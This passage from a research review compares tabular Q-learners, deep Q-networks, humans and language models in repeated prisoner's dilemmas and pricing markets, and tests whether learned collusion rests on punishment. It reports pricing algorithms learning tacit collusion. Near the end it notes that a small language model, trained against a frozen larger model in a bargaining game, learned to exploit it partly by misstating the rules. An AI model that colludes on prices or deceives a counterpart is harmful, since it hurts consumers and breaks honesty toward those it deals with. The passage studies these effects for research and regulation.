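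None of these studies varies the buffer size for two independent DQNs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Judging from the worked examples, the effect would depend on where the players start. Cooperation should take longer to appear with a buffer of 50,000 rounds than with one of 500 if the players start from mutual defection. If they start from mutual cooperation, the larger buffer should help them keep their response to defection, because at ε = 0.01 it would hold about 250 CD rounds instead of two or three.

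## Whether learned strategies hold up with new partners and after deviations

Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price and observing the response. This is one of four tests of whether learned cooperation holds up. Only the relearning test lets the agents keep learning during the test.

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can show | What it can miss |
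|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deviation | Makes one player defect once, then lets both frozen policies continue | Whether cooperation returns, and whether that one defection pays | Other deviations that pay more |
| Best reply | Holds one player's frozen policy fixed and computes the other's most profitable strategy | Whether any deviation pays | Whether cooperation survives an accident |
| Re-matching | Pairs frozen players from separate training runs | Whether a strategy works outside its original pair | Whether a new partner could exploit it |
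| Relearning | Pairs players from separate runs and lets them keep learning | How quickly cooperation can form again | How much of it the players carried over from training |

### The tests on two familiar strategies

In an example with payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12 and γ = 0.9, Alice and Bob both play win-stay, lose-shift and are cooperating when a researcher makes Alice defect once. She gets 50 and Bob gets 12. Both defect in the next round and get 25 each, then they cooperate again. Compared with continued cooperation, Alice gains 10 in the first round and loses 15 in the second, or 13.5 after discounting. The defection therefore lowers her total discounted payoff by 3.5 and Bob's by 41.5.

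If both play grim trigger instead, Alice gets 50 once and 25 in every later round. Defecting leaves her 125 worse off, and the two players never cooperate again.

In the best-reply test, Bob's policy is fixed, so Alice faces an ordinary four-state decision problem that can be solved exactly. By the conditions Usui and Ueda derived, win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger both pass at γ = 0.9, so Alice cannot gain from any plan of defection, however long. The test therefore does not distinguish the two strategies, although win-stay, lose-shift players reach cooperation from all four states within two rounds and grim-trigger players cooperate only if they start from CC.

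A forced deviation can also make cooperation look better protected than it is. Suppose that R is 32 instead of 40, Alice always cooperates and Bob plays win-stay, lose-shift. Alice earns 32 per round, worth 320 in total. If a researcher makes her defect once and then returns her to her usual policy, Bob defects in the next round while she cooperates. That earns him 50, so he keeps defecting. Alice gets 50 once and 12 in every later round, worth 158 in total, so her defection seems to be severely punished.

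But if Alice defected in every round, Bob would alternate between cooperating and defecting, earning her 50 and 25 in alternate rounds. Her discounted total would be (50 + 0.9 × 25)/(1 − 0.81) = 381.6, 19% more than from cooperating. The forced deviation lost money only because Alice followed it with a poor strategy.

### Sellers that collude only with their training partner

A firm would probably train its pricing program offline against a simulated rival before using it in a market against a different rival. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) studied this change of rival in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They trained 250 pairs of tabular Q-learners at each of eight cost levels, using the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues with 20 prices instead of 15. The average profit gain was between 70% and 87%, and when one seller cut its price, the rival punished it before prices gradually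 recovered.

When frozen sellers from runs that differed only in their random seed were paired, they fell back on average to competitive play and stayed there however long the simulation continued. When the new rival came from a run with different costs, the profit gain fell by 72% on average. This drop can't be due to changes in the competitive or monopoly profit, because the market is designed to keep each of them the same at every cost level.

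Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, meaning that each seller's policy fits the rival it trained with. Two pairs could settle on the same high price and still punish a price cut in different ways. In one example, the first pair returned to the high price from every state, while the second could end up at several prices. When a seller from one pair was matched with a seller from the other, they never reached the high price that both had charged in training.

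When the sellers kept learning with their new rivals, without exploring, collusion slowly returned to a relatively high level. In earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain similarly fell from 85% to about 20% before relearning partly restored it.

High prices carried over to new rivals when each seller could see only its own last price. This restriction reduced the number of states from 400 to 20 and forced the sellers to learn simpler patterns. At the higher cost levels, they still learned to charge high prices, and when sellers from different runs were paired with their strategies frozen, they earned almost exactly what they had earned in training. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

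However, a rival could undercut such a frozen seller in every period without punishment, so these sellers pass the re-matching test but would fail the best-reply test. The same is true of two players who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because they cooperate with any copy of themselves but a defector would earn T from them in every round.

### An audit of the punishment account

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) apply these tests most thoroughly, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of tabular Q-learners for two million periods each in the original market with 15 prices. The high prices replicated, with an average of 0.668 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

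The punishment pattern also replicated. When one seller was forced to make the most profitable one-period price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers later returned to their old pattern, after 4.7 periods on average. The price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, with an average gain of 0.035 in the first period and a loss of 0.208 afterwards.

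Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then checked whether the frozen policies behaved like a punishment scheme in other ways:

- When they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price rises set off the same price wars as price cuts.
- They matched each seller with a scripted grim-trigger rival that started at the cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut this rival and set off permanent punishment.
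- A seller's price was only weakly related to its rival's last price. The average rank correlation was 0.18, and it ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across sellers.
- In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 states led back to the same price or cycle of prices. These sellers would return to their old prices after any disturbance, whatever had caused it.
- Policies that punish price cuts do fit in a table of this size. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, and both worked.

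Training still accounted for part of the return to high prices. Trained pairs returned to their starting prices in 99% of trials, taking an average of five periods, while pairs with random Q-values did so in 70% of trials and took an average of 14.

The grim-trigger result is harder to interpret. A seller that had settled with its original partner on a price below the cooperative one may just have been moving to that price, which the scripted rival would treat as a defection.

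Re-matching frozen sellers from different runs in 2,000 random pairings cut the price index by 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. The index fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the drop was not due to sellers being used to different prices.

The best-reply test gave the strongest evidence against the punishment account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each seller's policy fixed and calculated the most its partner could earn against it with γ = 0.95. The best reply earned 17.5% more than the learned strategy on average, and up to 93.7% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best reply, and only one pair had both sellers doing so.

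A single price cut was therefore usually unprofitable, but a better plan of price cuts would have raised profits, as it did for Alice when R was 32. The sellers never discovered such plans because their exploration had faded. By then they visited only a small group of states, and their Q-values for other states were close to their starting values or based on a few visits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about what actually happens but haven't been tested on anything else.

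They conclude that high prices are robust in this market but the punishment mechanism is not. This matters for regulators because breaking up pairs of algorithms, for example when a new firm enters, would destroy the collusion at first, although sellers that keep learning can rebuild it.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' earlier finding that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium along the path of actual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that finding as ruling out only one-step improvements, after which the seller returns to its own strategy. If the earlier study computed full best replies, the two results conflict. Differences in training explain only part of the gap, because a best reply still earned 10.4% more on average when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule.

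### The case for learned punishment

Supporters of the punishment account can point out that an exact best reply is a demanding standard. A firm would need to know its rival's whole policy to compute one, and no learning program in these studies has that information.

Frick tested a wider range of deviations on his neural-network sellers. Of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83% were also unprofitable when repeated for five, and the rest gained only hundredths of a percent. No other one-period price change on the grid he tested did better on average than the standard one.

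The responses of Frick's sellers could depend on the size of the deviation. In the run he presents in detail, prices recovered after a small cut but settled near the competitive level after a large one. Most of the pairs of tabular learners, however, returned to the same prices from every state. Frick did not compute best replies, and he leaves re-matching sellers with new partners to future work.

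Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained 100 pairs of DQNs in the same kind of market. Their average price was 38% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Banerjee then froze the policies and moved one seller's price by two or three steps on the price grid for five periods. The other seller lowered its price by 0.7 to 0.9 steps after a cut and raised it by 0.8 to 1.3 steps after a rise. A forced cut of three steps was unprofitable.

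Unlike the tabular sellers, these DQNs therefore distinguished between price cuts and price rises. Their design probably helped, because Banerjee gave them a summary of recent play that recorded whether the rival's price had gone up or down, and let them match the rival or undercut it slightly. A seller that always matched its rival would also follow both price cuts and rises, so the loss from the forced cut is better evidence of deterrence than the direction of the response.

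In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), deep-learning sellers with limited stock responded only slightly to a forced deviation. The deviating seller broke even and its rival lost 0.2% of its profit, so sellers faced almost no deterrent to deviating.

Another way to test whether punishment matters is to interfere with it during training. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* penalized tabular sellers whose prices depended on whether their rival had just defected, and added invented experiences in which a defection went unpunished. Together, these changes reduced the profit gain from 88% to almost zero. They also greatly reduced collusion between DQNs.

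The results for each method alone are more informative about the mechanism. The penalty only partly reduced collusion, so some of the high prices may not have depended on punishment. The invented experiences had little effect, although they directly taught the sellers that undercutting is profitable. They should have reduced collusion more if it survived only because no seller tried undercutting. The rival's real responses may have offset their effect, which would support the punishment explanation. The study cannot settle the question because it was designed on the assumption that learned collusion works through punishment.

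### What carries over to two actions

Some of the evidence that sellers in the pricing market do not punish deviations would not rule out punishment in the prisoner's dilemma. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation from every state, as most of the tabular sellers returned to their high prices. They also defect after any round in which their actions differed, even when the other player was the only one to cooperate, which resembles cutting a price in response to a price rise. Yet win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if γ is high enough, and Bertrand and colleagues show that it is subgame-perfect. Since a strategy can respond to every disturbance in the same way and still make defection unprofitable, the best-reply test is needed to rule out punishment.

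Learners should pass that test more often in the smaller game, because they have only eight Q-values to learn instead of 3,375, and even brief exploration covers all of them many times. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, just under half of the runs ended in an equilibrium, compared with one pair in 1,024 in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study. The training settings differed, but the size of the game probably explains much of the gap.

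Re-matching should also do less damage with two actions, because there are only 16 memory-one strategies, so separate runs can learn the same one. For example, two players who learned win-stay, lose-shift in separate runs have identical policies and will cooperate straight away. With 15 prices there are more than 10^264 memory-one strategies, and two runs will almost never produce the same one.

Only 41% of den Boer and colleagues' runs ended with both players using win-stay, lose-shift. If a researcher re-matched players from all the runs at random, about 17% of the new pairs would consist of two players from win-stay, lose-shift runs. Some of the other pairs might also cooperate, but their cooperation could be easy to disrupt. For example, a win-stay, lose-shift player and a grim-trigger player keep cooperating if they start from CC. With payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12, a single accidental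 defection leaves the win-stay, lose-shift player alternating between 12 and 25 and the grim-trigger player alternating between 50 and 25.

This estimate is for learners who trained with one fixed partner. Kasberger and colleagues also trained learners with changing partners, which could favour strategies that work with many different partners.

Researchers have mostly tested DQNs' learned strategies by forcing deviations, which they have done only in pricing games. Hettich's and Banerjee's networks responded to price cuts, while Han's ignored them. Leibo and colleagues re-matched DQNs only to measure payoffs, not to test whether cooperation between particular partners survived. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied only tabular learners and left open whether deep networks learn to punish.

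In the prisoner's dilemma, the closest evidence comes from Bertrand and colleagues' self-play network, which learned win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy is a best reply to itself in their game, so in theory the network passes the best-reply test. If all five of their runs ended with this strategy, networks from different runs would also cooperate with each other.

None of these studies has applied the best-reply, re-matching or relearning test to two independent DQNs in this game. The first two tests would take little computing. A frozen network given only the last round has four possible inputs, so a researcher can read off its strategy and calculate the exact best reply.

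## Comparing Q-learners with humans and language models

Kasberger and colleagues had Q-learners and people play the same repeated prisoner's dilemmas so that their cooperation rates could be compared. A regulator needs this kind of comparison to judge whether two pricing programs that cooperate 40% of the time are a bigger problem than two human managers. The Q-learners mostly cooperated less than people did, but the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depended on settings that a researcher chooses before the first round.

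### People and tabular learners in the same games

Kasberger and colleagues fixed T, P and S at 50, 25 and 12, and combined three values of R with four of γ to make twelve games. For each game, they trained 1,000 pairs of tabular learners with a one-round memory and α = 0.15. They trained each pair until its strategies stopped changing, or for at most a billion rounds, and then measured cooperation with learning switched off.

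Earlier laboratory experiments supplied human data for eight of the games. For the other four, with R of 40 or 48 and γ of 0.9 or 0.95, Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants. Whenever a game ended, each participant started a new one with a random partner from the same group of ten, up to 15 games in total.

The learners' exploration faded to zero at different speeds, depending on the schedule. On the main schedule, each learner made about 1,900 random draws, enough to update each of its eight Q-values about 20 times by chance alone. On the slowest schedule, it made about 96,000, enough for about 1,000 chance updates per Q-value. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

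| γ | R | Humans | Q-learners, light exploration | Q-learners, heavy exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 80 | 39 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 89 | 66 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83 | 55 | 85 |
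| 0.95 | 48 | 88 | 60 | 91 |

Humans cooperated more than Q-learners with light exploration in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at γ = 0.75 and R = 40. Both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are equilibria in that game, so cooperation could have served the learners' interests, but they hardly ever learned to cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do better in such games because they have practised cooperation all their lives and can infer a partner's intentions, while a Q-learner learns from scratch.

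With fifty times as much exploration, the learners now cooperated slightly more than humans at γ = 0.95, by 2 percentage points at R = 40 and 4 at R = 48. In six harder games, they cooperated less than before. Average cooperation over all twelve games barely changed, from 25% to 26%.

The sharpest fall was at γ = 0.95 and R = 32, where 92% of the heavily exploring learners always defected. By Usui and Ueda's condition, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at R = 32 for any γ, but Kasberger and colleagues take it to be one here and so find the result striking. Only grim trigger could have sustained cooperation, and grim-trigger players rarely recover from a random move.

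In a further test, ε never fell below 0.05. Cooperation reached 92% at γ = 0.95 and R = 48 but only 0.4% at R = 32. The paper presents this as the main schedule with a floor on ε, but the decay rate it gives belongs to a schedule with more than 20 times as much exploration, so the floor was not the only change. At R = 40 the learners cooperated 74% of the time, although Meylahn and Schäfer's stability boundary predicts mostly defection for that game at any γ. Either a billion rounds were too few for the learners to leave cooperation, or the boundary is less accurate for these payoffs.

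Cooperation also depended on the learning rate α and the initial Q-values. At γ = 0.9 and R = 40, where the main runs reached 39%, cooperation was about 16% with α = 0.05 and about 20% with α = 0.25. The main runs started with Q-values below the lowest total a player could earn. Starting them at the highest possible total raised cooperation at γ = 0.95 and R = 48 from 60% to 75%, still below the 88% for humans.

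Kasberger and colleagues tried 75 combinations of memory length, learning rate and exploration. In every combination, humans were ahead by 20 to 50 points on average over the twelve games. The overall human lead is therefore robust, at least for tabular learners trained in this way, but the result for any single game can change with the settings.

### How each side cooperated

Kasberger and colleagues estimate that 83% to 95% of the participants in their four new games used some version of tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Many of these versions were lenient, such as tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. None of the participants seem to have used win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift.

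The learners relied mainly on those two strategies. At γ = 0.95 and R = 48, with light exploration, 64% of them learned lose-shift, 10% win-stay, lose-shift and 6% tit-for-tat. Oddly, the learners' cooperation in the table fell from 66% to 60% when γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95 at R = 48. This happened because more of them learned lose-shift, and two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round.

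In Bertrand and colleagues' proof, learners pass through lose-shift on the way from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. Many learners may still have been at this stage when exploration ran out. The effect of longer exploration fits this explanation. In the four games with high γ and R of at least 40, lose-shift became less common on the slowest schedules, and win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy once each learner made about 10,000 random draws or more.

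Almost no learner used grim trigger to sustain cooperation. A learner whose table matched grim trigger counted as always defecting unless both players were cooperating when training ended. This is reasonable, because two such players would otherwise defect forever.

The absence of grim trigger depended on how the learners were matched. When Kasberger and colleagues trained them in groups of ten that changed partners after each game, as the human participants did, lose-shift disappeared, tit-for-tat stayed rare, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. However, cooperation stayed below 10% except at γ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48.

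Restarting the game was not enough to cause this change. Two learners that played a series of separate games with each other still relied mostly on lose-shift and win-stay-lose-shift. Changing partners may have kept learners from adopting these strategies, because two learners have to adopt them at about the same time. Kasberger and colleagues add that groups of ten took longer to settle, which could also have affected what they learned.

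### The same incentives at different levels

Schaefer emphasises the similarity between humans and Q-learners. He simulated learners with constant α and ε, each between 0.01 and 0.1, in a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas. For each of 150,000 combinations of game and settings, he ran 100 pairs of learners for a million rounds. He compared the results with 24 games from laboratory experiments and found a correlation above 0.8 between human and Q-learner cooperation.

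This correlation uses different measures of cooperation for humans and Q-learners. For humans, Schaefer used the share of participants who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. For Q-learners, he used the share of pairs that had learned cooperative strategies, meaning that they would not stay in mutual defection and neither player would be exploited in more than half of all rounds. A person who opens with cooperation and then follows grim trigger therefore counts as cooperative, but a pair of Q-learners using the same strategy does not.

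Schaefer also approximated each of the 24 laboratory games by averaging the 100 simulated cases closest to it on two indices, rather than simulating the game itself. The first index measures by what margin the game satisfies the condition for grim trigger to be an equilibrium. The second compares how strongly players are drawn towards cooperation and towards defection if they choose between grim trigger and always defect. This second index needs a correction for exploration, which Schaefer set to zero for humans. The correlation therefore depends partly on how well these indices summarise what matters in a game.

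Across the twelve games in the table above, the cooperation rates of humans and lightly exploring Q-learners have a correlation of 0.87, yet humans cooperate 29 points more on average. With heavy exploration, the correlation is 0.79. Both humans and Q-learners cooperate more when R or γ is higher, so a regulator could use data on either group to judge which markets are at greater risk of collusion. To predict how much collusion there will be, the regulator would need to know the programs' settings.

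In a 2023 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's cooperation rate hardly changed with R or γ. Newer models may well respond differently.

### Language models with and without training in the game

Most studies of language models in the prisoner's dilemma describe the game in a prompt and record what the model chooses. The model's weights stay fixed, so its behaviour comes from earlier training on text and general fine-tuning, whereas a Q-learner learns its behaviour entirely from playing the game.

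*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each game had a 0.8 probability of continuing after every round. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not communicate with the model. Cooperation rose to 84% with a single chat before each game and to 85% with a chat before every round.

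The model's behaviour hardly depended on communication. It cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, and its play without chat mostly matched tit-for-tat. When cooperation broke down without chat, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases. The model then punished for 2.4 rounds on average, longer than humans did.

Participants who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the model than with another person, although the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. The most common strategy seemed to be tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the model, at 40% each. These estimates are uncertain because unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same until somebody defects, and only about 16% of rounds came after a defection among participants who chatted with the model. By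 contrast, a researcher can read a Q-learner's strategy directly from its table, including its response to events that never happen.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested language models in the prisoner's dilemma before and after training them on its payoffs. They labelled the actions A and B and did not name the game, so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. Before training, every model they tried earned more than mutual defectors would. They then trained each model against itself with a standard method that makes an action more likely if it led to higher payoffs than average. Like independent Q-learning, this method does not account for the other player learning too. After training, all the models ended in mutual defection.

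A different training method, called Advantage Alignment, prevented this in most runs. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's usual result. Standard training reinforces an action according to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term,

constant × other player's advantage × sum of the player's own recent advantages.

This term reinforces actions that help the other player when the model has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player when the model has been doing badly. The trained models cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, but defected against a player that always defected. When Piche and colleagues removed the extra term, every run ended in defection. The method needs access to the other player's advantages during training, which a firm would not normally have for a rival's program.

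Piche and colleagues instructed a language model to reciprocate, using only a prompt. It played something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same approach did not produce robust cooperation in two more complicated bargaining games.

Prompted language models often cooperate a great deal, but models trained on their own payoffs can end up defecting, as Q-learners do. Cooperation by prompted models therefore does not show that language models in general are more cooperative than Q-learners. A fair comparison should include trained models, because they, like Q-learners, have adapted to the game.

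### What a fair comparison has to match

In the main experiment by Kasberger and colleagues, each learner kept the same partner throughout, while the human participants changed partners. When the learners also changed partners, the gap between them and the humans widened. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, also compared play with fixed and changing partners. With changing partners, humans cooperated 28.5% of the time and several open-source language models more than 80%. In that condition, however, only one of the two models playing each other remembered earlier rounds, whereas two people would both remember them.

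**Exploration during the test.** Kasberger and colleagues switched off the Q-learners' exploration before measuring cooperation, but people still make mistakes when they play. The researchers estimate that participants in the four new games departed from their strategies in 1% to 4% of choices. Errors at such rates can greatly reduce cooperation between grim-trigger players. Suppose that ε is 0.05 during the test, so each player errs in 2.5% of choices, and that games last 20 rounds on average. Two grim-trigger players would then cooperate in only about half of their choices, compared with 93% for two win-stay, lose-shift players. Without errors, both pairs would always cooperate.

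The human averages include games in which participants were still learning, while the Q-learners' averages cover only play after training. In the four new games, human cooperation rose from 68–73% in the first one played to 86–99% in the last. At γ = 0.95, it was 93% in the last game for both values of R, compared with 85% and 91% for the heavily exploring learners. These learners' small lead over humans therefore disappears if the comparison uses experienced participants.

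For language models, the distinction is less clear. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that prompted models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. They can do this with fixed weights because the record of play is in the prompt. A frozen Q-learner with a memory of one round can react to the last round but cannot revise its strategy.

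Whether the opponent is learning also matters. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a frozen version of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a bargaining game, and the small model learned to exploit it, partly by misstating the rules. The small model learned to cooperate instead when they trained it against a frozen model that had learned through Advantage Alignment.

**Memory.** Memory length affected Q-learners' cooperation less than R or γ did. At γ = 0.95 and R = 48, lightly exploring learners cooperated 60% of the time with a memory of one round, 49% with two and 46% with three. With heavy exploration, a second round of memory raised cooperation in the same game from 91% to 100%. Memory length can have a far larger effect on language models. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds their models were given. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B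 cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds of history and 21% with 80. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games.

Liu and colleagues traced much of this effect to the content of the history. When they replaced the real history with invented cooperative rounds and kept the prompt the same length, cooperation largely recovered. A comparison should therefore report how much of the past each player sees and what happened in it.

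**Length of training.** The 240 human participants played about 183 rounds each on average, whereas the stopping rule requires a Q-learner to play at least 100 million. On the main exploration schedule, however, a learner makes on average only one more random draw after about 14,500 rounds. Stopping a run early can also lead to the wrong conclusion about who exploits whom. In the bargaining game, the model training against GPT-OSS-120B did poorly for about the first 50 training steps, then began to exploit it.

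**Number of runs.** At γ = 0.9 and R = 40, the lightly exploring learners' cooperation had a standard deviation of 45 points across runs. The standard error of the average is about 1.4 points with 1,000 runs, but it would be 20 points with five, the number Bertrand and colleagues used for their network. Liu and colleagues ran each setting three times. That is enough to detect a fall from 92% to 21%, but they could easily miss a moderate one. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. If a quarter of all runs fail this way, three runs would include no failures 42% of the time.

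The spread also shows differences in behaviour that the average doesn't. At γ = 0.95, lightly exploring learners cooperated 55% of the time with R = 40 and 60% with R = 48, but the standard deviation was 47 points in the first game and 26 in the second. With R = 40, most pairs cooperated either nearly all the time or hardly at all. With R = 48, most learners played lose-shift, and many pairs alternated between cooperation and defection.

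When results are divided like this, statistical significance can be a poor guide to the size of the average difference. Kasberger and colleagues used a test that ranks all the observations and ignores how far apart they are. At γ = 0.9 and R = 40, humans were 41 points ahead of the lightly exploring learners, but the difference was not significant, probably because many pairs of learners ranked above every human group and many others ranked below. At γ = 0.95 and R = 40, heavily exploring learners were only 2 points ahead of humans, but the difference was highly significant. Most pairs probably cooperated almost all the time and so ranked above the human groups, while a minority that defected pulled the average down.

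The human and algorithmic spreads are not directly comparable. Each human observation is the average of a group of ten people, which evens out individual differences, whereas each algorithmic observation comes from a single pair.

### Applying tabular results to DQNs

Some findings from tabular Q-learning concern the game itself and hold for any learner. If a player remembers one round, the payoffs and γ determine which strategies are best replies, whether the player stores its values in a table or a network. For example, win-stay, lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium at R = 32 for either tabular learners or DQNs.

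DQNs probably also cooperate more when R is higher, since humans and tabular learners both do. The effect of γ is less certain. DQNs with a higher γ defected more in Leibo and colleagues' games, though in those games defection increased rewards only after a delay.

The cooperation rates and strategy shares do not carry over in the same way, because they depend on how the learner updates its estimates. For example, the path to lose-shift in Bertrand and colleagues' proof relies on the estimates for different states changing separately. A DQN's network shares weights across states, which could disrupt this path, so a DQN might pass through lose-shift quickly or never reach it.

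Kasberger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that tabular learners with a longer memory probably cover most algorithmic behaviour in a game this simple. They cite Hettich's pricing experiments, in which networks and tables gave comparable results, but Deng and colleagues found clear differences between the two. In their conclusion, Kasberger and colleagues are more cautious and leave open whether replacing the table with a network could close the gap with humans. The experiments so far support only the more cautious position.

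DQNs also have more settings that could change the result. Son and colleagues had to choose the hidden layers (two, with 32 and 16 units) and how often to copy the target network (every 16 rounds). *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the quality of a DQN's Q-value estimates depends on such settings and on the length of training. Changing only the exploration schedule raised cooperation among tabular Q-learners from 55% to 85% at γ = 0.95 and R = 40, so one DQN configuration would be a poor basis for a general claim about how DQNs compare with people.

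A direct test would train independent DQNs and tabular learners in the same twelve games, with the same exploration schedules and both kinds of partner matching. Under the original stopping rule, 12,000 runs would take nearly four years on one machine, since 100 million rounds take almost three hours at 10,000 rounds per second. Most of those rounds are needed only to confirm that a strategy has stopped changing, so a researcher could use shorter runs and check at several points whether the learned strategies have changed.
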